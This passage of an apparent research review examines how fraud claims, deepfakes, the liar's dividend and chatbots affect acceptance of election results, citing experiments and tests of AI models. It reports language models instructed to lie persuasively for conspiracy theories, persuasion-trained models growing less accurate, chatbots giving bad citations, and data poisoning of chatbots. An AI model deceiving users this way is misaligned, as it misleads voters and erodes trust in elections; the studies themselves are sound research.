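| Four alleging fraud | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Eight alleging fraud | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| Four alleging fraud, four correcting it | −0.09 | −0.18 |

*(Change in confidence in elections, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw non-political tweets.)*

Seeing eight tweets instead of four made little difference overall, but it mattered more among people who approved of Trump. Their confidence fell by 0.21 standard deviations after four tweets and 0.34 after eight. Democrats' confidence did not fall significantly in either case.

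The corrections appear to have undone a little over a third of the damage, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and there was almost none among Republicans. Carey (2024) points out that the experiment did not check whether people believed the corrections. They may not have, or they may have accepted that a particular claim was false and still thought that something must be wrong with the count. Berlinski and colleagues suggest that Republicans might have listened more to a conservative magazine or a Republican official.

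The tweets had almost no effect on support for democracy itself, which the survey measured with questions about army rule and strong leaders who ignore elections. Political Science Now's *Trump and Trust* summarizes a different survey experiment, in which fraud claims made attitudes toward both elections and democracy more negative. The two results are compatible if the questions differed enough, since someone can be unhappy with how democracy is working and still prefer it to army rule.

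These numbers are hard to scale up to a real dispute. A politician who alleges fraud for months reaches people far more often than an experiment does, so the total damage could be much larger. But many of those people have heard the claim before, and each repetition may add less. Berlinski and colleagues cite research that followed the same voters through the 2016 campaign and found that Trump's supporters did not measurably lose confidence while he was warning of fraud, and that their confidence rose after he won.

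They also describe an experiment by Bethany Albertson and Kimberly Guiler (2020) that came closer to measuring losers' consent. Participants who read that experts considered the 2016 election vulnerable to manipulation and fraud were less willing to accept the outcome. Honest warnings about election security, including warnings about what AI could do to voting machines, may therefore reduce acceptance even if nobody attacks the machines.

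### When AI argues for the false side

Unlike a tweet, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a large language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and the version arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive. People whom the model had misled rated it more informative and collaborative than did people whom it had corrected, and they came away trusting AI more.

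Some of the results were more encouraging. Very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory than when it argued for it, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But these safeguards depend on whoever runs the model, and a campaign spreading a fraud claim would choose a model that complied and would not tell it to be accurate.

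*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why such arguments work. The researchers tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts added up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models mattered less. Persuasion training and better prompts worked by getting the model to supply a lot of relevant information quickly, but they also made it less accurate, according to the researchers' check of 466,769 claims.

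A disputed count suits this style of argument because precinct returns, turnout figures and canvass corrections contain a lot of detail that readers can't easily check. Kontek's list of suspicious commissions persuaded Poland's justice minister, and a chatbot could produce a similar list for any county and defend each entry. But neither study was designed to test voters whose candidate had just lost. They might be easier to convince than the participants, or they might already have made up their minds.

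Fake videos may also do damage that lasts after they are exposed. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they showed, even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the harm. If the same applies to election workers, a clerk shown burning ballots in a fake video might remain under suspicion even after everyone accepts that the video is fake. But the experiment measured reputations, and did not test whether doubts about a clerk lead people to doubt who won.

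### Calling real evidence fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022, to measure the effect named in its title. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then saw a response the researchers had written for the politician. One version claimed that nobody can tell what is true anymore, and another blamed political opponents and the media. In four of the experiments, a comparison group saw no response.

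Among people who had read about the incident, claiming the story was fake raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the claim appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it attacked opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Support rose even among people from the other party.

The same tactic mostly failed against video, with no significant gain in support in three of the four tests. In the fourth, just after the 2022 midterms, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. More people had heard of deepfakes by then, which may have made the excuse more believable, but partisan feeling was also running high. The wording may also explain part of the difference between text and video, because the politician only had to call the written report false but had to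 claim that the video was a deepfake.

The evidence that the politicians gained because people believed them is weaker. In the final experiment, which had the clearest question about belief, 44% of people who saw no response thought the politician had made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who saw him dismiss it as misinformation. Earlier experiments found no clear change in belief. Some people may have just liked that the politician fought back.

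Another experiment compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but better than the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So politicians may gain little more from claiming misinformation than from a plain denial. However, deepfakes may also have made plain denials more believable by creating doubt about what is real, and the experiment could not detect this because all its participants already lived in a world with deepfakes.

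*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) did find a large effect for video. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany, most of them students, watched a genuine clip of one of two American state legislators slurring their words during a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the legislator either apologized or said the clip was a deepfake. On a 7-point scale, those who read the deepfake claim rated the legislator's leadership ability 1.2 points higher and moved 0.9 points toward believing the video had been manipulated.

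This does not contradict the American results, because the comparison was different. Schiff and colleagues compared the deepfake claim with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms that the accusation is true. The German team estimates that only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points came from viewers thinking the video was fake. Much of the rest may reflect the harm the apology did to the politician. The experiment is good evidence that a politician caught on video does better by lying than by confessing, but it can't show that lying makes up for the harm the video did.

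The German study does resemble a local election dispute in one respect. Its participants had hardly any prior opinion of the legislators, just as most voters have no opinion of their county clerk. A false denial may work better when viewers don't know how the person usually talks or behaves.

The Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol tried this tactic in real life in July 2023, when he said that a damaging recording was AI-generated and argued that anyone could now imitate a voice. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes investigations that found the recording authentic and analyzes how people reacted to his post. Most commenters rejected his claim because they thought AI could not have produced the recording's inside jokes and local expressions. But people who comment on a politician's posts are not typical of the public, and the commenters' reasoning is much weaker now that AI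 can imitate such jokes and expressions.

The evidence in an election dispute is often written, such as tally sheets, affidavits and audit reports. These experiments suggest that such evidence is easier to dismiss than video. But participants could not check whether the politician was lying, whereas Venezuelan voters could compare the opposition's tally sheets with what they had seen themselves.

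### Hearing that a campaign used AI

Losers could also reject a result because they have heard that the other side used AI to deceive voters. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, tested whether such news makes elections seem less fair. In June 2024, they gave each of 1,985 Americans either no text or a short text about one way campaigns use AI: to deceive, to reach voters or to organize their own work. People who read about deception were more worried and more likely to say that campaigns were breaking the rules of decent politics. Their views on whether elections are fair did not change significantly.

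A follow-up experiment with 4,451 people attributed the deception to one party. Neither the party's supporters nor its opponents liked it any less afterward. Readers instead became more opposed to AI, with support for an immediate halt to developing and using powerful AI rising from 29% to 38% in the first experiment.

This is evidence against the idea that people start to doubt elections as soon as they learn about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of blaming AI for a defeat, as Gustavo Petro did in Colombia, because participants read only a few sentences, five months before the election. After a defeat, the losing side's supporters have a reason to connect deepfakes to the result, and their candidate usually makes that connection for them. A better test would give the same text to the losing side's supporters in the week after an election.

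### Facts about how elections work

*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on two ways to restore trust in elections. The first experiment began just before the 2022 US midterms with about 3,800 people. One group read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Trump's claims about 2020. Another received prebunking, which here combined a warning about false claims with facts about election security from a federal agency. A third read something unrelated. The team repeated the design in Brazil in February 2023, seven weeks after the riot in Brasília, using messages from Bolsonaro's allies and the electoral court. The Brazilian experiment had 2,949 participants, according to the research magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

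| | Unrelated text | Officials from the loser's side | Prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| US, Republicans only | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Brazil: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Brazil, warmest third toward Bolsonaro | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

Both approaches helped, often most among the people most inclined to believe in fraud. The 11-point rise among Republicans who read about Republican officials is large for a few minutes of reading, though most of them still did not accept Joe Biden's victory. In Brazil, prebunking did better on most of the other measures. It reduced estimates of how common fraud was, while the statements from Bolsonaro's allies did not.

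The researchers questioned the Americans again in December and January. By then, nearly all the effects of reading about Republican officials had become too small to detect. In December, people who had received prebunking still thought fraud had been less common in 2020 than the comparison group did. The later estimates were imprecise, so the other effects may not have disappeared.

In a third experiment, with 2,030 of the same Americans in January 2023, the team tested whether prebunking needs the warning. Much of the theory behind prebunking is based on inoculation, the idea that people resist a false claim better if someone has told them to expect it. Facts without a warning improved five of six measures of confidence and fraud beliefs, while the same facts with a warning did not clearly improve any. In a direct comparison, the two versions differed reliably on only one measure. The facts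 therefore seem to work at least as well without the warning.

The warning may even have made the facts less convincing to some people. Among Republicans, 41% of those who read an unrelated text believed a set of false statements about elections, compared with 24% of those who got the facts with a warning and 20% of those who got the facts alone. Many Republicans distrust fact-checkers, and the warning may have sounded to them like a fact-check. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, says in Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025) that prebunking works because it gives people "novel facts about how elections are secured". Scientific American (2025) lists some of these facts, including that officials regularly update voter lists and that voting-machine software is rigorously tested.

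Confidence hardly changed in the third experiment, however. About 87% of people were confident in the 2022 election whichever text they read, though many were already at the top of the scale and could not become more confident. False beliefs did fall, which suggests that people can learn that a claim is false without changing their overall view of elections.

Mackenzie Lockhart and colleagues (2024) applied prebunking to slow counts in *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*. Informational videos reduced the distrust that long delays cause, according to the summary in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026). The finding is practical because officials know in advance which states count slowly and why. Pennsylvania could have explained in October 2020 that Trump's early lead would shrink,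 and California could give a similar explanation before every election, since an explanation given after the lead changes sounds like an excuse.

*Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation What Works* (Democratic Erosion, 2024) reviews nine kinds of intervention and concludes that corrections given before or after a false claim generally work and do not make people distrust accurate information. This seems to conflict with the experiment with tweets, in which corrections had weak effects. But people in that experiment had just read fraud claims from politicians, many of whom they liked, while Carey and colleagues gave people the facts and then asked questions, without showing them a new false claim in between. Their test was easier than a real dispute, in which the other side keeps arguing its case.

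Prebunking can also raise confidence in a dishonest election. Venezuela's electoral council could have sent voters a reassuring description of its machines in July 2024, and some would probably have believed it. The American and Brazilian experiments used true facts, and people improved at telling true statements from false ones, which is a better goal than confidence alone. A reassuring message deserves trust only if voters or parties can check what it describes.

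### AI-written prebunking before the 2024 election

False claims appear faster than experts can answer them, so researchers have tried having AI write the prebunking. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024), 4,293 registered US voters read an AI-written article that either prebunked one of five election rumors or, as a control, discussed working from home. They all then read a human-written article promoting the rumor. Prebunking left belief in the rumor about half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 10 than it would have been, mostly by preventing an increase. Belief rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people without prebunking and fell slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78, among those who had it.

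Model-written articles that researchers had reviewed were no more persuasive than unreviewed ones. An election office could therefore respond to a new rumor within an hour. Somebody should still check the facts, because the experiment measured only whether the articles persuaded people. A wrong number in an official message would give the losing side a real mistake to point to.

The team's larger experiment, published in July 2026, spanned the 2024 presidential election. The survey firm YouGov questioned 5,432 registered voters between October 24 and November 4, and 4,385 of them again between November 11 and 15, after Trump had won. The two surveys make it possible to compare the effect of information with the effect of the election result.

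Each participant was assigned one of two topics. One was voting by non-citizens, with claims from lawsuits in Arizona and Nevada. The other was errors in voter rolls, with stories about dead voters in New Mexico and voters supposedly more than 150 years old. About nine in ten participants talked to a chatbot and the rest read articles, all produced by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the participants received prebunking on their topic, while the others received material on making a voting plan and on voting rights for people with felony convictions. Everyone then read two real, published articles promoting the rumors.

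The chatbot followed a script so that it would deliver the same facts as the articles. It raised each rumor, gave the facts against it, asked what the participant thought and answered questions. One part of the software classified each of the participant's messages, another kept track of the script, and a third wrote the replies.

| | Belief in the rumor at the start | Effect right away | Effect after the election | Confidence in the national election at the start | Effect right away | Effect after the election |
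|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.7 | **−0.32** | **−0.20** | 7.0 | **+0.16** | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.5 | **−0.29** | −0.07 | 8.4 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Independents | 4.4 | **−0.30** | **−0.35** | 6.8 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Republicans | 7.1 | **−0.31** | −0.19 | 5.8 | **+0.25** | +0.06 |

*(All scales run from 0 to 10. Bold effects are statistically significant.)*

Prebunking had a real but small effect on belief in the rumors. Republicans and Democrats started about 4.5 points apart, and prebunking moved Republicans by 0.31 points, or 7% of that gap. The typical Republican still leaned toward believing the rumor. About three-fifths of the overall effect again came from preventing the false articles from raising belief.

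Prebunking also reduced belief in the topic that participants had not discussed, by 0.48 points right away and 0.44 after the election. These effects are at least as large as those on the rumors it addressed. Participants may have learned a general lesson about election rumors, which would be valuable because nobody can prebunk every rumor in advance, or some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly. A general lesson could also make people slower to believe true allegations, such as the illegal ballot collection in North Carolina in 2018. The results do not show whether this happens, because all the rumors were false.

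Nearly a third of the people assigned to the chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. Excluding them and the people who barely opened their articles raises the immediate effect on rumors from 0.32 to 0.46. The smaller figure is more trustworthy because people dropped out more often when the conversation was about fraud than when it was about voting plans, so the groups that remain after the exclusions are no longer strictly random. The smaller figure is also more realistic, since an election office cannot make anyone finish a conversation.

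### Information against winning

The initial gain in confidence was small, at 0.16 points. By mid-November it was 0.08 points, with a margin of error from about −0.06 to +0.21. That range includes both zero and the initial gain, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain disappeared.

Trump's victory had a much larger effect. In the researchers' statistical model, a Republican would be 0.18 points less confident than a Democrat right after the reading and 0.82 points more confident after the election, if the two started with the same confidence and were alike in every other way the survey measured. This one-point swing is about six times the immediate effect of prebunking.

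Party and ideology usually go together, and conservatives also gained confidence relative to liberals. The same model can therefore describe a more typical pair. Suppose that a conservative Republican starts at 5.8 and a liberal Democrat at 8.4, the averages for their parties, and that they are alike in other respects. Just before the election, the Democrat would be ahead by

0.821 × (8.4 − 5.8) + 0.176 + 0.236 ≈ 2.5 points

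where 0.821 is the weight the model gives to starting confidence, and the other two numbers are the effects of party and ideology. After the election, the weight falls to 0.445 and the effects of party and ideology reverse, so the Democrat's lead becomes

0.445 × (8.4 − 5.8) − 0.821 − 0.502 ≈ −0.2 points

A large gap between the parties closed within about two weeks, leaving the Republican slightly ahead. Some of this change is regression to the mean, as in Ayyadurai's graphs of Michigan precincts, but none of the prebunking effects were nearly as large.

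Belief in the rumors changed less. The corresponding swing between Republicans and Democrats was about half a point, and the effect of prebunking was still detectable. This may be because the rumors concern questions of fact, such as whether thousands of dead people are registered in New Mexico, and a good explanation remains relevant whoever wins. Confidence in the national election may be closer to a general feeling about the system, which improves when people's side wins even if they learn nothing new about the count.

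Linegar and colleagues think the winner effect made the gain in confidence harder to detect. That is plausible, because large swings for other reasons add noise, but the main explanation may be that the gain fades within days. In the team's earlier experiment, prebunking also raised confidence in the national election by about 0.19 points, and that gain was no longer significant a week later, even though the election had not yet taken place.

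Trump's fraud claims stopped when he won, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of his victory from the effect of the claims ending. If the latter mattered much, a losing candidate who concedes could preserve some of the confidence that a defeat would otherwise destroy.

The experiment did not include the case that matters most for losers' consent, which is voters who believe a rumor and then see their side lose. Democrats lost in 2024, but they mostly disbelieved these rumors from the start, and prebunking had no clear effect on them after the election. Republicans, who believed the rumors, won. They could provide the missing case if they lose in November 2026. The experiment shows that information can weaken a rumor for a week or more, but it gives no reason to think that information can replace the confidence people get from winning.

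### Conversations with believers

Prebunking is meant for people who have not yet made up their minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) tried to change the minds of people who already believed a conspiracy theory. Many researchers had thought that such people hardly respond to evidence. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot answered those reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

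The theories in that experiment were mostly old, and the model could draw on years of published evidence against them. After an election, claims are new and the facts are still emerging. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) comes closer to that situation. The researchers recruited people with conspiratorial views in the days after the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). Conversations with a model reduced belief in both cases. In some analyses but not others, these people were also less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

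In these experiments, the conversations worked better than a fact sheet or a chat about something else. Linegar and colleagues found that articles reduced belief in rumors about as well as a chatbot did, though so few participants read articles that the study could have missed a modest difference. The results may differ because many voters in the election study did not believe the rumors to begin with. Believers have particular reasons that a chatbot can respond to and a general article may not mention. The chatbot in the election study also followed a script. An election office with little money should probably publish clear articles first and offer a chatbot to people who still have questions.

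After a disputed election, a chatbot would also have to respond to claims that nobody has yet investigated. Voters in Kraków correctly suspected a mistake in the totals at commission 95, but an AI system trained to reduce suspicion might have told them that officials rarely make such mistakes. A better answer would have explained how to compare the result with the first round and how to ask for an inspection.

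News of who won an election reaches almost everyone, but these remedies work only on people who see them, and the experiments pay participants to look at them. *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, by Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, used surveys and records of online behavior from around the 2020 and 2022 elections to study what Americans encountered. Few people got one-sided news online, yet reporting that questioned fraud claims often failed to reach the public. If AI-written prebunking lowers belief in a rumor by 0.32 points among those who read it, but only one voter in ten does, the average effect on the electorate is about 0.03 points.

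## Tests of chatbots and recorded uses of AI in disputes

Few voters will read a prebunking article, but many already ask AI questions. Roughly a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day, and 60% read AI summaries of search results, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). Elections are a small part of this use. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Others probably got such information from AI search summaries and did not count that as using a chatbot.

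### What chatbots tell people who suspect fraud

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six chatbots between February and August 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar. The researchers used the profiles and posts of real election deniers to pose as people who believed common false claims, such as that voting machines are rigged or that noncitizens vote in large numbers. When a chatbot disagreed, they pressed it again. All six declined to endorse the claims every time, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

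Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, had feared the opposite, because chatbots often come to agree with a persistent user. He told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that the chatbots often praised the user's patriotism or sympathized with the suspicion, then gave the facts against it. He thinks this persuades people better than scolding them.

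The details were less reliable, and half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A suspicious voter who checked that point might distrust the rest of the answer. Many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down. Norden does not know what chatbots should do if agencies long treated as reliable start publishing false claims about elections.

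The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, ran a similar test in June 2026. It wrote five leading questions about election controversies in each of ten states and put them to six models in English and Spanish. The models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They affirmed it in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. The main difference between models was in how often they hedged:

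| Model | Hedged, English | Hedged, Spanish | Affirmed, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 22% | 16% | 4% or less |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 18% | 18% | 4% or less |
| GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4% or less | 4% or less | 4% or less |

Each model answered only 50 of these questions per language, once each, so the gap between Muse Spark and Gemini in English is two answers. An AI model scored the answers, and analysts who checked a 5% sample judged its scoring between 92% and 100% accurate, so its errors could outnumber the affirmations it found. The figures are better evidence that affirmations were rare than that their rate was 1%.

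Five of the six models failed to refute a question about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Some hedging may have been accurate, though, because an operative ran an illegal scheme of that kind there in 2018.

Both tests used only false or misleading claims, so a chatbot that rejected every allegation of fraud would have scored perfectly. That chatbot would also have wrongly told Venezuelans to trust the result their electoral council announced in July 2024. A better test would include true claims, such as the one about swapped totals in Kraków, and count both false claims accepted and true claims rejected.

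ISD also asked ordinary questions about how to vote. The models gave complete and accurate answers to 71% of these in English and 55% in Spanish. Their mistakes could create grievances after an election. In Arizona, voters whose signatures did not match had five calendar days after election day to fix the problem, which in 2026 meant until November 8. Every model except Gemini gave an outdated deadline of five business days, or November 10, in at least one language. A voter who waited until November 10 because of this would have lost their vote and had a fair complaint, but the county would not have been at fault.

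### Making fakes and recognizing them

The Brennan researchers also tried to produce false evidence of fraud with image, video and audio tools. Every tool they tested made some convincing material. The results included a picture of someone filling a drop box with mail ballots, a forged federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and a scene from an invented raid on a voter registration drive. Many tools refused some requests, but inconsistently, even between versions of the same product. Norden was surprised that tools often added persuasive details nobody had asked for, such as government seals.

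*Fake Image Factories*, an earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that leading image generators created election disinformation in 41% of cases. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, someone who tries five times has a 93% chance of getting at least one usable fake. Refusing some requests therefore does little to stop a determined forger, who can also switch to another product. By contrast, a chatbot that answers voters' questions correctly nine times out of ten helps most of the people who ask.

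The researchers then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images the same product had made. Some described the events supposedly shown or credited the images to real photographers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found similar mistakes with genuine material. Grok and one Gemini model mistook a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election victory celebration.

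A California law that took effect on August 2, 2026 requires AI companies to put hidden labels in the images their tools generate. Most chatbots do not look for these labels, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). Norden describes Gemini as the exception. It read the labels, made fewer mistakes, and told users to look for other evidence as well. That advice is sound because an image without a label could be an ordinary photograph or a fake made with a tool that doesn't add labels.

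Chatbots are therefore much better at answering questions about whether voting machines are rigged than about whether a particular video of a county clerk is real. Disputes after an election often depend on the second kind of question.

Chatbots can also do badly with new claims. On October 20, 2026, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The likely reason is that the tools had little to check the video against. But in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly rejected the premise of a question that blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a monastery. Fact-checkers had already examined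 that claim.

Norden is right that fraud claims repeat old themes, which he finds somewhat reassuring. A chatbot can explain in general why late-counted ballots are normal. But if a rumor is about 300 ballots that appeared in one precinct at midnight, nobody can say what happened until a local official finds out, so an honest chatbot would have to say that it does not know yet.

### Safeguards that come and go

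In October 2026 the Brennan Center repeated its image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real safety improvements at only one company. Ahmed describes these changes:

| Product | First tests | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Made cartoons or refused |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on images | No visible watermark |
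| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

OpenAI had decided to answer requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons, so that people would be less likely to mistake the images for evidence. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes other measures. ChatGPT now takes information about registration and polling places from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that checks it with election officials. OpenAI bans the use of its products for election interference and adds an invisible watermark to images made with them. It also offers a public tool for checking images, but it recognizes only those made with OpenAI's products.

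ChatGPT receives live vote totals from the Associated Press for elections in the United States and Brazil, which is the measure most relevant to disputed counts. This lets it correct false reports of the totals on election night. However, voters who see a lead disappear in a chat window may be as suspicious as those who see it on television. The feed would be more useful if ChatGPT also explained which ballots officials had yet to count.

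These safeguards are mostly voluntary, so companies can drop them. Before the 2024 elections, the main AI companies signed an agreement in Munich to limit deceptive AI content. Norden says the agreement's website seems to have disappeared, and he knows of no recent reports on whether companies are keeping their promises. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Senator Warner wrote to tech companies in March 2026 to recommend new measures. A company's rules also cannot restrain someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

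### Recorded uses before and after the vote

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found 215 instances of generative AI use across 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* (Van Damme, 2025), written for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, presents all 215 as deepfake disinformation. But its breakdown includes helpful uses, such as making campaign material more accessible, so the number of deceptive cases must be lower. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined a separate collection of cases from that year and found no deceptive intent in half of them.

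The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the 2024 US presidential election, though it had little data on how such disinformation affects voters. Its review of the following year, Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025), describes newer kinds of misuse, including financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, disinformation that is harder to debunk, and data poisoning, in which people plant false material for chatbots to pick up. People who run scams or try to reduce turnout can do serious harm, but they are not trying to make the losing side reject the result.

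Graphika, which sells social network monitoring, reports that influence operations are moving toward attacks on electoral institutions as well as candidates. Its evidence comes from three elections in early 2026. In Bangladesh, fabricated videos accused the election commission of filling ballot boxes in advance. Before the Tibetan exile community's vote, the Chinese state-linked operation Spamouflage published AI-generated articles in English and Tibetan that attacked candidates. AI-generated articles and YouTube videos also accused the exiles' election commission of ignoring legitimate complaints. In Colombia, 176 fake accounts posted large numbers of links on X, but Graphika found signs only of automated posting, not of AI.

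Only the Tibetan case involved an operation that Graphika linked to a state. The three elections show that people now use AI to discredit election commissions, including the commission of a small exile community whose language few propagandists can write. All three took place within six weeks, and without a comparison with earlier years they cannot show whether this use is increasing.

Most recorded uses date from before the vote or concern candidates, and very few concern a result:

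| Case | When it appeared | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan exile election, 2026 | Mostly before the vote | Candidates and the election commission |
| Talarico video, Texas, 2026 | During early voting | A candidate |
| Fake image of results, Utah, 2025 | Before the polls closed | The result |
| Imran Khan's speech, Pakistan, 2024 | After the vote | The result |

Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes the Utah image, which showed invented results while people were still voting. The state's top election official warned voters about it. If such an image had shown the eventual loser ahead, some of that candidate's supporters might have seen the real count as a reversal.

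Material released before a vote can still affect whether people accept the result. A video of stuffed ballot boxes could prepare losing voters to suspect fraud, as Donald Trump's warnings about mail ballots did in 2020. But nobody has measured whether the Bangladeshi videos made losing voters there less willing to accept the result.

### Imran Khan's victory speech

Pakistan's politicians already used AI heavily in 2024. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, Carr and Köhler (2024) found that AI disinformation that year was rarer and less effective than expected, but that AI played a larger part in the campaigns in Pakistan, India and Indonesia.

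Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, was in prison during the election on February 8, 2024. His party's candidates ran as independents because the party had lost the right to use its cricket-bat symbol on the ballot. They won about 93 seats in the National Assembly, more than any party, but Khan's party said they had won about 170. When his rival Nawaz Sharif claimed victory, Khan's party released a video in which an AI copy of Khan's voice rejected the claim and congratulated his voters on winning. The party disclosed that the voice was AI-generated. It had first used the technique in December 2023, for a speech based on notes Khan had passed to his lawyers.

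The evidence about the count came from polling station forms rather than the speech. Candidates said the forms did not match the official constituency totals. Officials had also suspended mobile phone service on election day and released results late. In Karachi, a politician from another party gave up a provincial seat that officials said he had won, because he believed Khan's candidate had beaten him. The election commission denied systematic rigging, and Khan's opponents formed the government.

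AI therefore helped weaken acceptance of a result that many people had good reason to doubt. A party official could have read out the same words, but supporters wanted to hear from Khan, and the government had made that impossible. However, others could copy his voice too, and shortly before the vote a fake recording had used it to call for a boycott. His supporters could no longer tell whether a message was real by how it sounded, and had to rely on whether it came from the party's own accounts.

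### What the record misses

Recorded cases are mostly those that somebody noticed and could identify as AI. Suppose 100 crude fakes and 100 convincing ones circulate during an election, and fact-checkers catch 80 of the crude ones and 10 of the convincing ones. Nearly nine in ten of the recorded fakes would be crude, and readers might wrongly conclude that AI fakes are easy to spot.

The number of recorded cases also depends on how many journalists are looking for them. Van Damme reports 30 incidents each for India and the United States, although India has several times as many voters. Countries with few recorded cases often had less press coverage or less internet access. The records can also make AI's role look larger than it was, because a deepfake that hardly anyone saw may still make the news, and a false rumor that spread without AI never enters a database of AI incidents. Nobody could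 identify the original source in 46% of the 2024 cases, so the records cannot show how many came from foreign governments.

The chatbot tests have different limits. ISD asked each question once, with no earlier conversation, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces rather than the apps that voters use. It calls its results a best case because chatbots might resist less in a longer conversation. The Brennan Center's repeated questioning partly addresses that concern, but researchers posing as believers may give up sooner than real believers would. People who dislike a chatbot's answer can also go back to social media.

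Neither chatbot tests nor recorded uses of AI in disputes measure what people believe. A fake with a million views may have convinced almost nobody, and a good answer from a chatbot may have no effect on someone who has already decided the election was stolen. The persuasion experiments come closer to measuring belief, but they did not study real disputes over a count.

### Does the sceptical case cover acceptance?

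Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that commentators have greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections, because voters' choices depend mainly on party loyalty, identity and circumstances, and even expensive campaigns hardly change them. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. AI makes messages cheaper to produce but doesn't make voters notice them. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* likewise argues that misinformation has to be seen to have an effect, and that during a campaign it competes with everything else for voters' attention.

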